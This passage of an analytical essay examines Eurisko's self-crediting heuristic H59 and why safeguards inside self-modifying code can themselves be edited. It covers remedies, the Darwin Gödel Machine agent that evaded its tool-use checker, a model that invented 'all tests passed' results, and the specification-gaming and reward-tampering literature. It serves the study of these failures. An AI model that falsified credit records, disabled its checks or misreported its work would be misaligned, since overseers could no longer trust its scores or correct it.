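Deleting H59 would not have solved Lenat's problem, because Eurisko could have produced another rule with the same trick. Lenat found this "generic type" of trick particularly difficult to prevent, and he gave his reason in one sentence. It amounts to a short argument:

- Eurisko's rules can modify any of Eurisko's code.
- Any safeguard against bad rules is part of Eurisko's code.
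- Therefore the rules can modify any safeguard.

If Lenat had added a check that removed a rule's name from any conjecture the rule had not made, a rule could have edited the check so that it did nothing. Adding more checks to guard the first would not have solved the problem, because rules could have edited those too.

Lenat added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify, so a check kept there needed no other check to protect it from modification.

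Lenat does not report that a rule ever disabled a safeguard, but a single random edit could have done so. If an edit by any rule had broken the check on credit, every self-crediting rule would have kept its points until someone noticed.

### How much the rules could change

Eurisko ran on RLL, a representation language that Lenat had built with Greiner and another colleague. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a draft in Lenat's files, explains that RLL had units for its own basic operations, including GET (read a slot), PUT (fill a slot) and top-level control. RLL compiled its running code from these units, so changing a unit changed how the language worked.

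Greiner wrote a year later that essentially everything in Eurisko was explicit and easy to modify, using the same functions that edited ordinary facts. AM, by contrast, could not examine the functions that computed how interesting a concept was, much less change them. AM therefore already had the protection that Lenat later had to add to Eurisko, but only because it could not change any of its own rules.

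In practice the rules' reach was more uneven. By 1983 only about half of Eurisko's own functions had units, and its attempts at reprogramming succeeded only on functions that did. But Eurisko could still damage functions without units. It had conjectured that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object, was a special case of the more general test EQUAL. It then went through its own code replacing one with the other, and most of the replacements of EQUAL by EQ were "downright bugs". After it discovered the concept of Lisp atoms, the basic symbols and numbers of the language, it could also destroy its own working environment by overwriting data attached to them, and Lenat found this hard to prevent. Either kind of accident could have broken a safeguard that no rule targeted.

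A lock therefore has to cover the functions that a protected function relies on, as well as the protected function itself. In Lisp, one function normally calls another by name and gets whatever definition that name has at the time. If a locked function used EQUAL to compare two names, a rule could change the result by redefining EQUAL. Eurisko experimented with EQUAL when one heuristic suggested putting an EQ test in front of it, which made it faster and exposed a bug in that version of Lisp. That edit was harmless, but a bad edit to EQUAL would have affected every function that relied on it.

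The lock must also cover whatever enforces it. If PUT blocks changes to protected code, PUT and any list it reads must be protected too. Otherwise a rule could remove the lock and then edit the code it protected.

### The cost of locked code

Lenat stored Eurisko's control loops as units so that it could revise its own control code. He wrote that the attempt "has always resulted in bugs" because Eurisko's knowledge of programming and of models of learning was too poor. Locking the control code would have prevented these revisions, but they had never worked.

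Storing the loops as units also let Eurisko explain to a user what a function was for and how long it usually took. Its timing checks on rules depended on these units too. A lock need not remove these benefits, because they require reading the control code and its records but not changing the code. Lenat says only that the rest of the system could not modify the protected part.

Protecting the code would have restricted Eurisko much more if that code had included the standards for judging discoveries, because they differed between fields. In chip design, a device was interesting if it used less space or power than known devices, or was easier to produce. For invented games, Lenat planned to use criteria such as surprise endings. With fixed standards, Eurisko would have had AM's problem of judging a new field in the terms of an old one. A locked function that only added and subtracted points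 would have restricted it much less. The word "small" suggests that the protected code was something like this, but Lenat does not describe its contents.

### Three ways to stop H59

H59 got its Worth of 999 by putting false entries in a record, so it did not need to modify the code that computed Worth. That code worked correctly on the false entries, and locking it alone would not have lowered the score.

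Another remedy is to let only the rule interpreter, the part of Eurisko that runs the heuristics, write to the credit record. The interpreter has access to the name of the running rule. When that rule creates a conjecture, protected code could enter the rule's name in the record, and PUT could block any attempt by a rule to write there. H59 would have earned no credit because it created nothing. Eurisko already collected much of the necessary information, because its post-mortem on each rule recorded the new units the rule had created.

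Eurisko's flexible interpreter would have made the scoring code awkward to protect. Lenat describes several ways of running the pieces of a rule, depending on the time available, the number of relevant rules and the user's patience. Eurisko chose between these interpreters and occasionally synthesized a new one. Lenat could have left some of this code unlocked, but every interpreter would have had to report accurately to the protected code which rule was running.

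Contributions other than creating a unit, such as H5's choice of which slot to change, are also harder to credit. If the interpreter credited every rule that ran during a successful task, a rule could earn points just by running, but if it credited only the rule that created the unit, H5 would get no points for its choice.

The third remedy tests whether a conjecture depended on the rule credited with it. Eurisko would save its state before a task, run the task, and then run it again from the saved state without that rule. If the conjecture still appeared, the rule would get no credit for it. H59 would therefore get no credit for the conjectures it had merely added its name to, while H1 would keep credit for any conjecture that only it could produce.

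| Remedy | Effect on H59 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the function that computes Worth | None | Rules can still write false credit |
| Let only the interpreter write credit | It earns nothing | Contributions other than new units are hard to credit |
| Rerun without the credited rule | It earns nothing | Slow, and unfair to rules with duplicates |

If each task had two credited rules and Eurisko reran the task once for each rule, the 1,300 hours of fleet design would have grown to 3,900. Eurisko would also have had to repeat the same random choices in each run, since otherwise a conjecture might have disappeared by chance.

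Duplicates are a more fundamental problem. Lenat's log of 24 March contains six identical conjectures about H5, apparently made by six rules. If any one of those rules is removed, the others still produce the conjecture. A simple rerun test would therefore give none of the six any credit, even though there would have been no conjecture without them.

Game theory has a fairer method, the Shapley value. It adds the rules one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each rule the average of what it adds on arrival. Suppose that any one of the six rules is enough to produce the conjecture. Whichever comes first then adds everything and the rest add nothing, so each rule gets a sixth of the credit. H59, as a seventh rule, would add nothing in any order and get nothing. To calculate this directly, Eurisko would need the result for every combination of the seven rules:

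number of combinations = 2⁷ = 128

All three remedies leave one weakness, because a rule like H1 calculated the Worth of its own conjectures. An edit that replaced the calculation with 999 would have made every conjecture from that rule look excellent. Both the interpreter and the rerun test would have credited the rule, because it would have created the conjectures and they would not have existed without it. To stop this, protected code would have had to rate the conjectures too, or Eurisko would have had to delay credit until it had tested them.

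### Which code Lenat locked

Lenat does not say which of these things his protected code did, or whether it worked. If it stopped tricks like H59's, it must have controlled or checked the credit record as well as the formula. Johnson describes the cheating rule but doesn't mention any protection against it.

The credit code was not locked in March 1981. At task 77 in the 24 March log, Eurisko edited a copy of the slot in which H5 credited itself. The edit changed which rule's Worth was used in setting a new task's priority. It did not change the credit entry, which was in the same few lines of code.

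Anyone looking for the protected code in the recovered source could start with three functions named in Lenat's log of 20 March. The garbage-killing rule uses ApplyRule to run other rules, and H1 uses CreateUnit to make a conjecture and PUT to fill in its slots. If Lenat moved the writing of credit to the interpreter, the change should be in or near these functions. A lock against editing might be a test in PUT that rejects certain names.

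The version of Eurisko that seveno4 got running compiles from a single file, EUR, which narrows the search for the protected code. The accompanying instructions cover compiling, starting and stopping the program but do not identify a protected part, and White_Flame describes the code as dense and often uncommented. About half the functions had no unit, so the lack of one does not prove that a function was protected. The protection may also be missing if the files are older than H59.

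### Time limits, statistics and Lenat's morning review

Eurisko's other checks were mostly for detecting wasted time. It recorded the average time and space each function used, and how much these varied. Individual rules were supposed to take about a minute, and defining a new unit about ten seconds. A large departure from the usual figures could expose an infinite loop even when nothing in the code looked circular. Such loops were a real danger. Johnson describes "mutant" heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly.

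For the wargame, Lenat added heuristics that decided when to stop a simulated battle by comparing the two sides' strengths over time. If one side's advantage kept growing, they projected a winner, and if the strengths stayed about the same for several rounds, they declared a draw. These checks were also heuristics, so they had the weakness Lenat described.

The 1980 draft paragraphs give the example of a housekeeping rule that destroys any unit that forces Eurisko to keep too many running statistics, and note that the rule might eventually apply to itself "and suicide". Such a rule could also have deleted a heuristic that checked for loops, if that heuristic needed many statistics. Eurisko would then have lost the check without any rule editing it.

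Lenat's own review avoided the regress differently from the protected code. It made the second premise false because Lenat was a safeguard outside Eurisko's code. No rule could edit the judgement he applied when he checked the results about every 12 hours.

Lenat could still be slow to notice a problem. A simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so Eurisko could run 24 to 360 battles in 12 hours, and a self-crediting rule could influence the agenda throughout that time. H59 was unusually easy to notice because its Worth was 999. A rule that put its name on only some of the good conjectures, and kept a Worth of around 750, would have given him less reason to investigate.

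Lenat writes that a user of Eurisko's normal interface could "request but never demand". A user's request went on the agenda with a very high priority, but another task could still come before it. Eurisko tried to respond quickly to interruptions only because of heuristics about courtesy, so a bad edit to those heuristics could, in principle, have made it slower to respond to the person checking it.

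Lenat could also stop the program from the underlying Lisp system, as he did on 20 March to inspect H2. As long as that interrupt worked, he didn't have to rely on Eurisko itself. Lisp therefore had to be protected too, which made Eurisko's ability to damage its Lisp environment more serious than an ordinary bug.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A similar problem arose much later in a self-modifying program whose scoring function was hidden from it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The language model stays fixed. An agent reads the logs of its past performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own Python code to add it. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that can still edit code join an archive, from which the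 system picks the parents of later versions. In the main experiment, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix a fault in the language model. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything.

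Each new agent's score was its average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2. On each task, an agent could get up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. If it avoided this completely, it could get up to another point for using tools every time it called the model.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add a special marker to its records whenever it really used a tool. A marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. The agents could not see the checking functions while modifying themselves, and they were told not to change the markers. But they could edit the code that wrote the markers, because it was part of their own program.

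The system ran for 150 iterations. The best legitimate result came from an agent called node 96, which averaged 1.67, consistent with two tasks at 2 points and one at 1. Node 96's ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried different ways of dealing with false calls, such as removing them from the output.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. Its code stored each tool's name, input and result in a different format, without the markers the checking function searched for, so the function found nothing. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking.

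Hiding the scoring function, like locking Eurisko's formula for Worth, protected the scoring code but failed because the code worked as written on records that the scored program controlled. H59 added false entries to a record, and node 114 stopped making true entries.

Node 114's change may not have been an attempt to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a move to a "structured format instead of text markers", which could be ordinary cleanup. The agent did break an explicit instruction, but it could not see how the markers affected its score. The system rewarded the change either way. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, so a false perfect score can spread without any intention behind it, as H59's rating could.

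Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking functions from the agents made objective hacking less frequent, though they don't report by how much. A better remedy for node 114 would be to record tool use outside the agent's code, for example in the sandbox where its commands run. This is equivalent to letting only Eurisko's interpreter write credit. A version of the rerun test would also work, with researchers putting the markers back, running node 114 again and checking whether the invented tool calls reappear.

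The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a part that agents could not change, which maintained the archive and chose parents. Zhang and colleagues explain this restriction as a way to save computing time, not as a safety measure, and suggest letting agents modify that process in future. Elsewhere they raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, which is close to Lenat's solution.

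Later systems have changed some of the parts that were fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Under such a measure, a self-crediting agent would be harder to detect from its own score alone, and false scores among its descendants could still mislead the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can modify its own modification procedure. Its agents would not necessarily have access to the scoring code, but they could edit any safeguard that the designers put in the modification procedure, and Lenat's regress would start again.

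## Heuristics as parasites

In biology, a parasite feeds on a host and gives nothing in return. Similarly, a program in a population is a parasite if it gains from other programs' work, contributes nothing, and makes the population perform worse. In Eurisko, a rule could gain a higher Worth or more computing time. H59 meets the first two conditions, because its rating of 999 rested on conjectures that other rules had made. The third is harder to judge, since Lenat doesn't say how the false rating affected the rest of the program.

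### What H59 cost the other rules

If Eurisko gave every listed discoverer full credit, H59 did not reduce the credit of the rules whose conjectures it added its name to. It could still have left them less computing time, because its Worth raised the priority of any task about it.

H1 would probably have passed over H59. It looked for rules whose results were only occasionally good, and nearly everything credited to H59 was good. A likelier source of tasks was the heuristic that recommended generalizing any operator that had often succeeded. Suppose that this heuristic had a Worth of 700 and set priorities by the same average as H1:

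priority of generalizing H59 = (999 + 700) / 2 = 849.5

priority of generalizing a rule with a Worth of 700 = (700 + 700) / 2 = 700

Eurisko would have worked on H59 before almost any legitimate rule. The variants this work produced would normally have inherited H59's rating of 999, so tasks to study them would also have gone near the top of the agenda. Even a variant with broken signing code would have started with that rating. But Eurisko could lower a unit's rating when work on it wasted time or led to nothing, so the diversion may not have lasted.

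Meanwhile, some tasks further down might not have run, because a session could end with hundreds still waiting, as the one on 20 March 1981 did. H59 therefore probably harmed other rules by misleading Eurisko about where to spend its time. The extent of the harm is unknown, because Lenat doesn't report how many tasks H59 attracted.

### Self-triggering rules and the elimination rule

The "mutant" heuristics that Johnson describes also wasted computing time, because they did little except trigger themselves. But they did not use anything that other rules had produced, and would have looped just as long in a program without other rules. They were closer to weeds, which crowd out other plants without feeding on them, than to parasites.

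It is not always clear which rules belong in this group. H1 and its variants, for example, kept proposing more variants of H1. If each of them led to one new variant per round, their number would double each time. Starting from H1 and its first five variants, ten rounds would give

6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 rules

The actual growth was much slower, but it still produced mostly near-copies. Yet Lenat wanted heuristics to work on heuristics, including themselves. H1's work on itself would have been worthwhile if one of the variants had been a better rule, and nobody could know that in advance.

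The elimination rule does not meet the first condition, because deleting other heuristics earned it neither Worth nor credit. It might have gained computing time by removing its competitors, but its list of heuristics to delete also included the rule itself.

| Rule | Gained from others' work? | Contributed nothing? | Harmed the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 | Yes, Worth | Yes | Probably, by diverting time |
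| Self-triggering rule | No, it only took time | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Elimination rule | No | Yes | Potentially, by deleting good rules |
| H1-1, a copy of H1 | Yes, it inherited H1's Worth | Nothing that H1 didn't | Slightly |

H1-1 fits the definition better than the two malfunctioning rules below H59 in the table, although it did nothing unusual. It started with the Worth rating H1 had earned, and its proposals duplicated H1's. This mild parasitism was a normal result of copying a rule's Worth along with its code.

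### Where the label came from

Lenat called both of his examples "bugs", and the passage describing them does not contain the words "parasite" or "virus". Johnson wrote that the self-crediting rule "had learned how to cheat".

The parasite label was in print by 1988, in Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Comparative Ecology*, which compares biological ecosystems, markets and Eurisko as models for software that improves by evolution. The paper defines parasites as systems that "consume resources while returning nothing of value". This is broader than the definition above, since it does not require a parasite to use anyone else's work, and it covers both the self-crediting rule and the infinite loops. The paper does not discuss the elimination rule. The label may be slightly older, because Drexler had already written about Eurisko in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

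Miller and Drexler also write that, according to Lenat, Eurisko consistently found new ways to enter infinite loops when it ran for long periods. They give no reference for this, and Lenat mentions the danger of such loops in his 1983 paper but doesn't say how often they occurred. Lenat had used Xerox's machines, so Miller and Drexler may have heard it from him or his colleagues. If they are right, loops were a much more common problem than self-crediting, which Lenat reports for only one rule.

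A reference page about Eurisko on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, says that some of the discovered heuristics "resembled viruses" and gives the self-crediting rule as the example. "Parasite" is a better word, because a virus gets its host's cells to copy it, whereas H59 put only its name in other units, not its code. Its high Worth could have led Eurisko to copy it, but any highly rated rule had that advantage. The page also says that self-crediting caused the rule to be used more often. That is plausible, because Worth helped decide which of several relevant rules ran first, but Lenat does not report how often H59 ran.

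### Credit at no cost

Miller and Drexler explain H59 in economic terms. A rule's rating, which they call its interestingness, was a claim on the computer's time, and the rules could create such claims from nothing. When H59 added its name to a conjecture, it gained Worth without giving anything up, and no other rule lost Worth unless the discoverers shared the credit.

Worth also differed from money in that a rule did not use it up by proposing tasks. The rule's rating could still fall later if the work wasted time or led nowhere.

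Miller and Drexler argued that a ban on self-crediting would not have been enough, because groups of rules would have begun to reward each other. They also expected "kickbacks", in which a rule passes resources to another rule that already rates it highly. Eurisko's formula for priorities shows how a rule could benefit from this. Suppose that H1 regularly proposes work on some rule R, and that R puts H1's name on good conjectures instead of its own. If this raises H1's Worth by 100, H1's next task on R gains 50 points of priority. R benefits without crediting itself, and H1's code does not have to change.

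Miller and Drexler go further and list "self-rewarding" as Eurisko's typical evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rival can displace once it is common. This is doubtful for H59, which needed other rules to make conjectures. A population made up only of copies of H59 would have nothing to sign. The description better suits a rule that made worthless conjectures and gave them all a Worth of 999, since it could reward itself without help from other rules. Miller and Drexler present many of their points as hypotheses that still needed testing.

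They were also dissatisfied with Lenat's protected meta-level. To stop parasites, it would have had to include everything that assigned ratings, which would have left a large part of Eurisko unable to adapt. They proposed a currency instead. A heuristic would pay for its computing time and for the services of other heuristics. It would charge its own users enough to cover its costs, plus a royalty for the heuristics that had created it. Several creators would divide the royalty by prior agreement, like stockholders.

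In such a system a useless loop eventually runs out of money, even if nobody recognizes that it is a loop. Suppose two rules start with 50 units each and take turns paying each other 10 units to run. These payments leave their total unchanged, but each run also costs the rule that runs 2 units for processor time. After 40 runs each rule has 10 units left, which is less than the 12 it needs to run again, and the loop stops.

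A fixed supply of currency alone would not have stopped H59. If H59 could have added its name to the list of creators, it would have taken part of their royalties without changing the total amount of currency. Miller and Drexler's market therefore also needs ownership records that other rules cannot alter. They proposed protecting these records with encapsulation, which prevents one part of a program from directly changing another's data. Their market still needs some protected code, but that code does not specify which heuristics are good.

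In Miller and Drexler's proposal, the money would come from funders outside the system, who would pay only for end results and leave the heuristics inside to judge the intermediate steps. This would have been fairly easy in the wargame, where a fleet either won its simulated battles or lost them. Set theory had no comparable test, so a human would have had to decide which concepts deserved payment. Miller and Drexler point out that Lenat was already doing something similar by adjusting the protected heuristics and giving computers to the versions of Eurisko he found more promising.

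Miller and Drexler expected a market-based Eurisko to still have some problems. A heuristic could sell a worthless service by describing it falsely, and a market may produce too little of anything that benefits heuristics that haven't paid for it. Eurisko's learned prohibition on replacing AND with OR might have been such a benefit, since preventing bad variants saved time for every heuristic, including those that never consulted the prohibition. Miller and Drexler thought that programmers could turn many such benefits into services for sale, but they did not build a market-based Eurisko to test this.

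Another option was to stop using the rating to schedule tasks. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986) describes Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko that Kenneth Haase was developing at MIT. Cyrano had no priorities; it concentrated on one class of related tasks at a time and carried out all of them, in some order or at random. A self-crediting rule could not have moved its tasks ahead of others in the class, but a self-triggering rule could still have filled the class with useless tasks. Haase had spent some hours using Eurisko and had talked with Lenat, but his paper does not mention self-crediting or present the change as a defence against either kind of rule.

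### The bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already designed a system in which rules passed credit to each other. His classifier systems consist of simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a number called its strength. When its condition is met, a rule bids a fraction of its strength to act. A winning rule gives its bid to the rules whose messages met its condition, and posts its own message, which may meet the conditions of other rules. The last rule in a chain receives a reward from outside the system if the result is good. Holland called this method the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets to a fire.

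Suppose rule A responds to an outside signal, B responds to A's message, and C responds to B's message and earns a reward of 60. Each rule starts with a strength of 200 and bids a tenth of it.

| Rule | Start | Pays | Receives | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20, to the outside | 20, from B | 200 |
| B | 200 | 20, to A | 20, from C | 200 |
| C | 200 | 20, to B | 60, as the reward | 240 |

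In the first round, only C gains. In the second, C bids a tenth of 240, so B receives 24 and ends with 204. In the third, B's bid is slightly higher, so A begins to gain. The reward moves back along the chain by one rule per round, and no one has to work out what A contributed. If the rounds continue, each rule approaches a strength of 600, at which it bids 60 and receives 60.

Now add rule D, which also has a strength of 200. It responds to the same signal as A and posts a message that B would accept, although A's message is enough. D has in effect added its name to A's work. It pays 20 to act, and B's payment is split between A and D:

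A: 200 − 20 + 10 = 190

D: 200 − 20 + 10 = 190

A now finishes the round with 190 units instead of 200 because of D's claim. Unlike H59, D had to pay to make its claim, and it loses money in this round.

This does not get rid of D. Once the strengths of B and C have risen to 600, B gives up 60, and A and D receive 30 each. Both settle at a strength of 300, although D contributes nothing and A would have had 600 without it. If another rule then outbids A and sends the process in a worse direction, B and C also lose the strength they were receiving. D then meets all three conditions for a parasite, even though the system deducts strength for every action.

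Holland's systems had this weakness because several rules could act at once. The outside reward could also go to every rule active when it arrived, including rules that had not helped earn it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) used the same basic idea of assigning credit through an economy, but wrote that classifier systems never achieved their goal.

Eric Baum's own version, the Hayek Machine, lets only one agent act at a time, and the next agent buys the right to act from the current one in an auction. D could no longer collect a share alongside A. It would have to buy the right from A and resell it to B, and any agent willing to accept a smaller profit could outbid it. The machine was tested on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that it learned to solve harder versions than any earlier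 learning algorithm had. This is good evidence that payments can assign credit when there is a clear goal, but weaker evidence about Eurisko, which often had to decide for itself what was worth discovering.

### Parasites in Tierra

A few years after Miller and Drexler's paper, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a program in which parasites appeared in a more literal sense. In Tierra, small machine-code programs shared a computer's memory and copied themselves. Copying errors and other random changes produced variants. When the memory filled up, Tierra removed programs, generally starting with the oldest. Ray began with a single program 80 instructions long.

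Parasites soon evolved, including one only 45 instructions long. It had lost its copying code and used a neighbour's, which was possible because a program in Tierra could run another's code but not overwrite it. The parasite could copy itself faster because it was shorter, but it could not reproduce without a host nearby. Later some hosts evolved resistance, and others became what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves.

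The parasites in Tierra depended on copying code that every program could use, much as H59 depended on Eurisko's shared credit record. Both kinds of parasite would have failed in isolation.

Unlike H59, the parasites in Tierra had no score to inflate. Ray did not rate the programs, which succeeded by leaving copies, and the 45-instruction parasite really did leave copies. H59's Worth of 999 was supposed to show that the rule helped Eurisko make discoveries, which was untrue. Tierra also had no assigned task, so it is hard to say that its parasites made the whole system perform worse. Ray was interested in the variety they helped to produce.

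Tierra's hosts could evolve better defences, but Eurisko's rules may have had no way to do so. Parasites competed with their hosts for memory, so a resistant host could leave more copies than its neighbours, and resistance spread. If H59's signature did not lower the real discoverer's Worth, a rule that somehow blocked the signature would have been rated no higher than one that allowed it, and nothing would have led Eurisko to favour it.

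## Whether the episodes count as specification gaming

Specification gaming requires only a behaviour and a measure that rates it, whereas a parasite also needs other programs to live off. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

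The definition amounts to three tests:

- Someone has stated an objective.
- The behaviour satisfies that statement literally.
- The outcome that the designer intended does not follow.

The Lego arm passes all three. Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, surprised human experts, but it fails the last one because it helped AlphaGo win, as its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between these two cases and say they have no objective way to tell the good from the bad.

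Eurisko's tournament fleets are similar to AlphaGo's Move 37, an unexpected choice that served its designers' goal. Under the wargame's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. The game's designers had not foreseen such loopholes, but Lenat wrote that "our goal was to win the tournament", and the fleets won it.

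### Tampering, wireheading and plain bugs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing its formula, its output or the feedback that trains it. It can also feed false information to an unchanged reward function, which the paper calls input tampering. In the paper's example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

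"Wireheading" is an older word for some of this, recalling experiments in which rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centre by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues connect the word with changes to the reward function or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of the measurement process, including the information that reaches the scoring code. H59 was wireheading in this broader sense but not in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so "reward tampering" is the clearer term.

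A program can also go wrong when its specification is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalties. H59 is different because its behaviour raised its score.

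A plain bug is a fault that the measure does not reward. Eurisko broke parts of its own code by replacing EQUAL with EQ, for example, but nothing suggests that any rule gained Worth from the damage. Lenat called both H59 and the elimination rule "bugs", but they could still be specification gaming, because a program can exploit a bug in its scoring scheme. Krakovna and colleagues count the exploitation of simulator bugs as specification gaming, as when a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

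Recent papers often use the term "reward hacking", and most use it broadly. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, treat it as another name for specification gaming. They count an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. Its examples for coding agents include changing or deleting the tests that grade them, which fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering.

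The narrower distinction is also still in use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls specification gaming and reward tampering related but distinct when discussing an experiment in which language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks went on, in rare cases, to rewrite their own reward functions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) put gaming a training signal and breaking the limits of a training environment in separate sections of *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, but say that their categories overlap.

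### H59 under the three tests

Eurisko less clearly had a stated objective than a robot arm does, because it explored open-ended fields and nobody told it what to find. But it did have a stated measure, since a heuristic's Worth was meant to reflect how useful the heuristic had been to Eurisko.

One could object that no fixed measure can specify success in discovery. Cao and Yang argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) that the value of a new concept may become clear only after later work has used it, so current standards cannot reliably judge it. On this view, every Worth that Eurisko gave to something new was a provisional guess, and guessing wrong would not count as specification gaming.

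The objection is sound for a conjecture that looked promising and led nowhere, because its rating was a poor estimate of its usefulness. It does not cover H59, whose rating depended on other rules' conjectures and would have been just as high no matter how useless H59 was.

H59 passes the second test if satisfying the specification means having credit for successful conjectures. Without the formula, the evidence that H59 satisfied the specification is its resulting Worth of 999. It passes the third test because it contributed nothing. It also meets both parts of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, since Lenat did not intend the behaviour and it scored almost as highly as possible.

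*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter, formal standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

The toy model of Eurisko's rating shows that Worth was hackable in this sense. Suppose that an edit turns the model's honest rule, with its Worth of about 300, into one that makes no conjectures and only signs other rules' successes:

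Worth: from 300 to 999

successes per ten attempts of its own: from 3 to 0

The rating more than triples while the rule's real contribution disappears. If the self-crediting rule had started out useless, its rating would have risen without any loss of real value. Lenat doesn't say what H59 developed from, so it may have started out this way.

### Gaming the rating or falsifying the record

H59 arguably gamed the rating without tampering with anything. Eurisko's scoring code ran as Lenat had written it. Rules had permission to write credit entries, and H5 routinely did so. As far as the surviving sources show, Eurisko defined a discoverer only as whatever was named in the credit entry, and H59 met that definition.

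H59's choice of conjectures also resembles ordinary gaming. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, a language model works as a customer service agent and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model games the test if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. It controls which ratings get collected without faking any. H59 was similarly selective when it put its name only on conjectures with a high Worth.

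Lenat's phrase "finessing of EURISKO's evaluation mechanism" slightly supports the same reading. In bridge, a finesse is a legal attempt to win a trick with a card lower than one an opponent holds. More loosely, to finesse an obstacle is to get around it. Neither sense implies a forged record. But the evaluation mechanism could include the credit record as well as the formula, so the phrase does not settle the question.

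The opposing argument is that H59's entries were false. Unlike the customer service model, which gets ratings for its own conversations, H59 got credit for other rules' work. Lenat also kept the records for induction, and the false names made them useless for that.

To separate the two readings, we can ask whether the behaviour would still earn its score if the same scoring formula received only accurate information. If so, the fault is in what the formula rewards. If not, the behaviour depended on false information.

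| Case | What earned the score | Score with accurate information? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego arm | A high bottom face on the red block | Yes | Gaming |
| Boat in the game CoastRunners | Hitting the same three targets repeatedly | Yes | Gaming |
| Car with the GPS bug | Its reported position | No | Input tampering |
| Robot claw | Seeming, on camera, to hold an object | No | Close to input tampering |
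| H59 | Its name among the discoverers | No | Input tampering |

The boat and the claw both appear in Dharna and colleagues' collection. The boat never finished the race, but it did hit the targets and averaged 20 per cent more points than human players. The claw moved between the camera and the object, so a person watching from that angle thought the claw had grasped it. The claw is a borderline case because moving the hand was part of the task. Everitt and colleagues allow for ordinary variation in the scoring process's input, such as when an agent turns its head.

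One can still call H59's entries accurate by insisting that "discoverer" meant only "name on the list." Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty of this sort, since whether something counts as tampering with the reward function depends on which part of the world one treats as that function. The difficulty is worse in Eurisko because heuristics, ratings and credit entries were all data that rules could edit.

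Even so, the evidence favours the second reading, that H59 falsified the record. Lenat intended credit to include contributions like H5's choice of which slot to change, but H59 added its name to conjectures that other rules had already made. The entry was false in both Lenat's and Johnson's accounts.

The March logs record a random edit that inflated the Worth of a copy of H19. The edit changed the score itself and left the credit record alone, as a more direct form of tampering would have done. Everitt and colleagues' narrower sense of wireheading fits this edit better than it fits H59, although the copy did nothing to cause the change.

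Input tampering still counts as specification gaming in the broad sense. Everitt and colleagues at first distinguish reward tampering from gaming, but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming" in which false input makes the reward function return the wrong reward. Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming. They point out that designers often assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification, which was never true of Eurisko.

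The narrower label, wireheading, is more useful for choosing a remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends better reward specification for ordinary reward hacking, but a different architecture for wireheading. A better definition of a valuable conjecture would not have stopped H59, because it would have put its name on whatever conjectures the new definition favoured, whereas Lenat's protected code changed the architecture.

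### The rule against machine-made heuristics

The elimination rule passes only one of the three tests. Deleting every heuristic Eurisko had made was clearly not what Lenat wanted from a program for discovering heuristics. But he mentions no objective that the rule satisfied or score that it raised, and the rule was itself one of the heuristics to be deleted.

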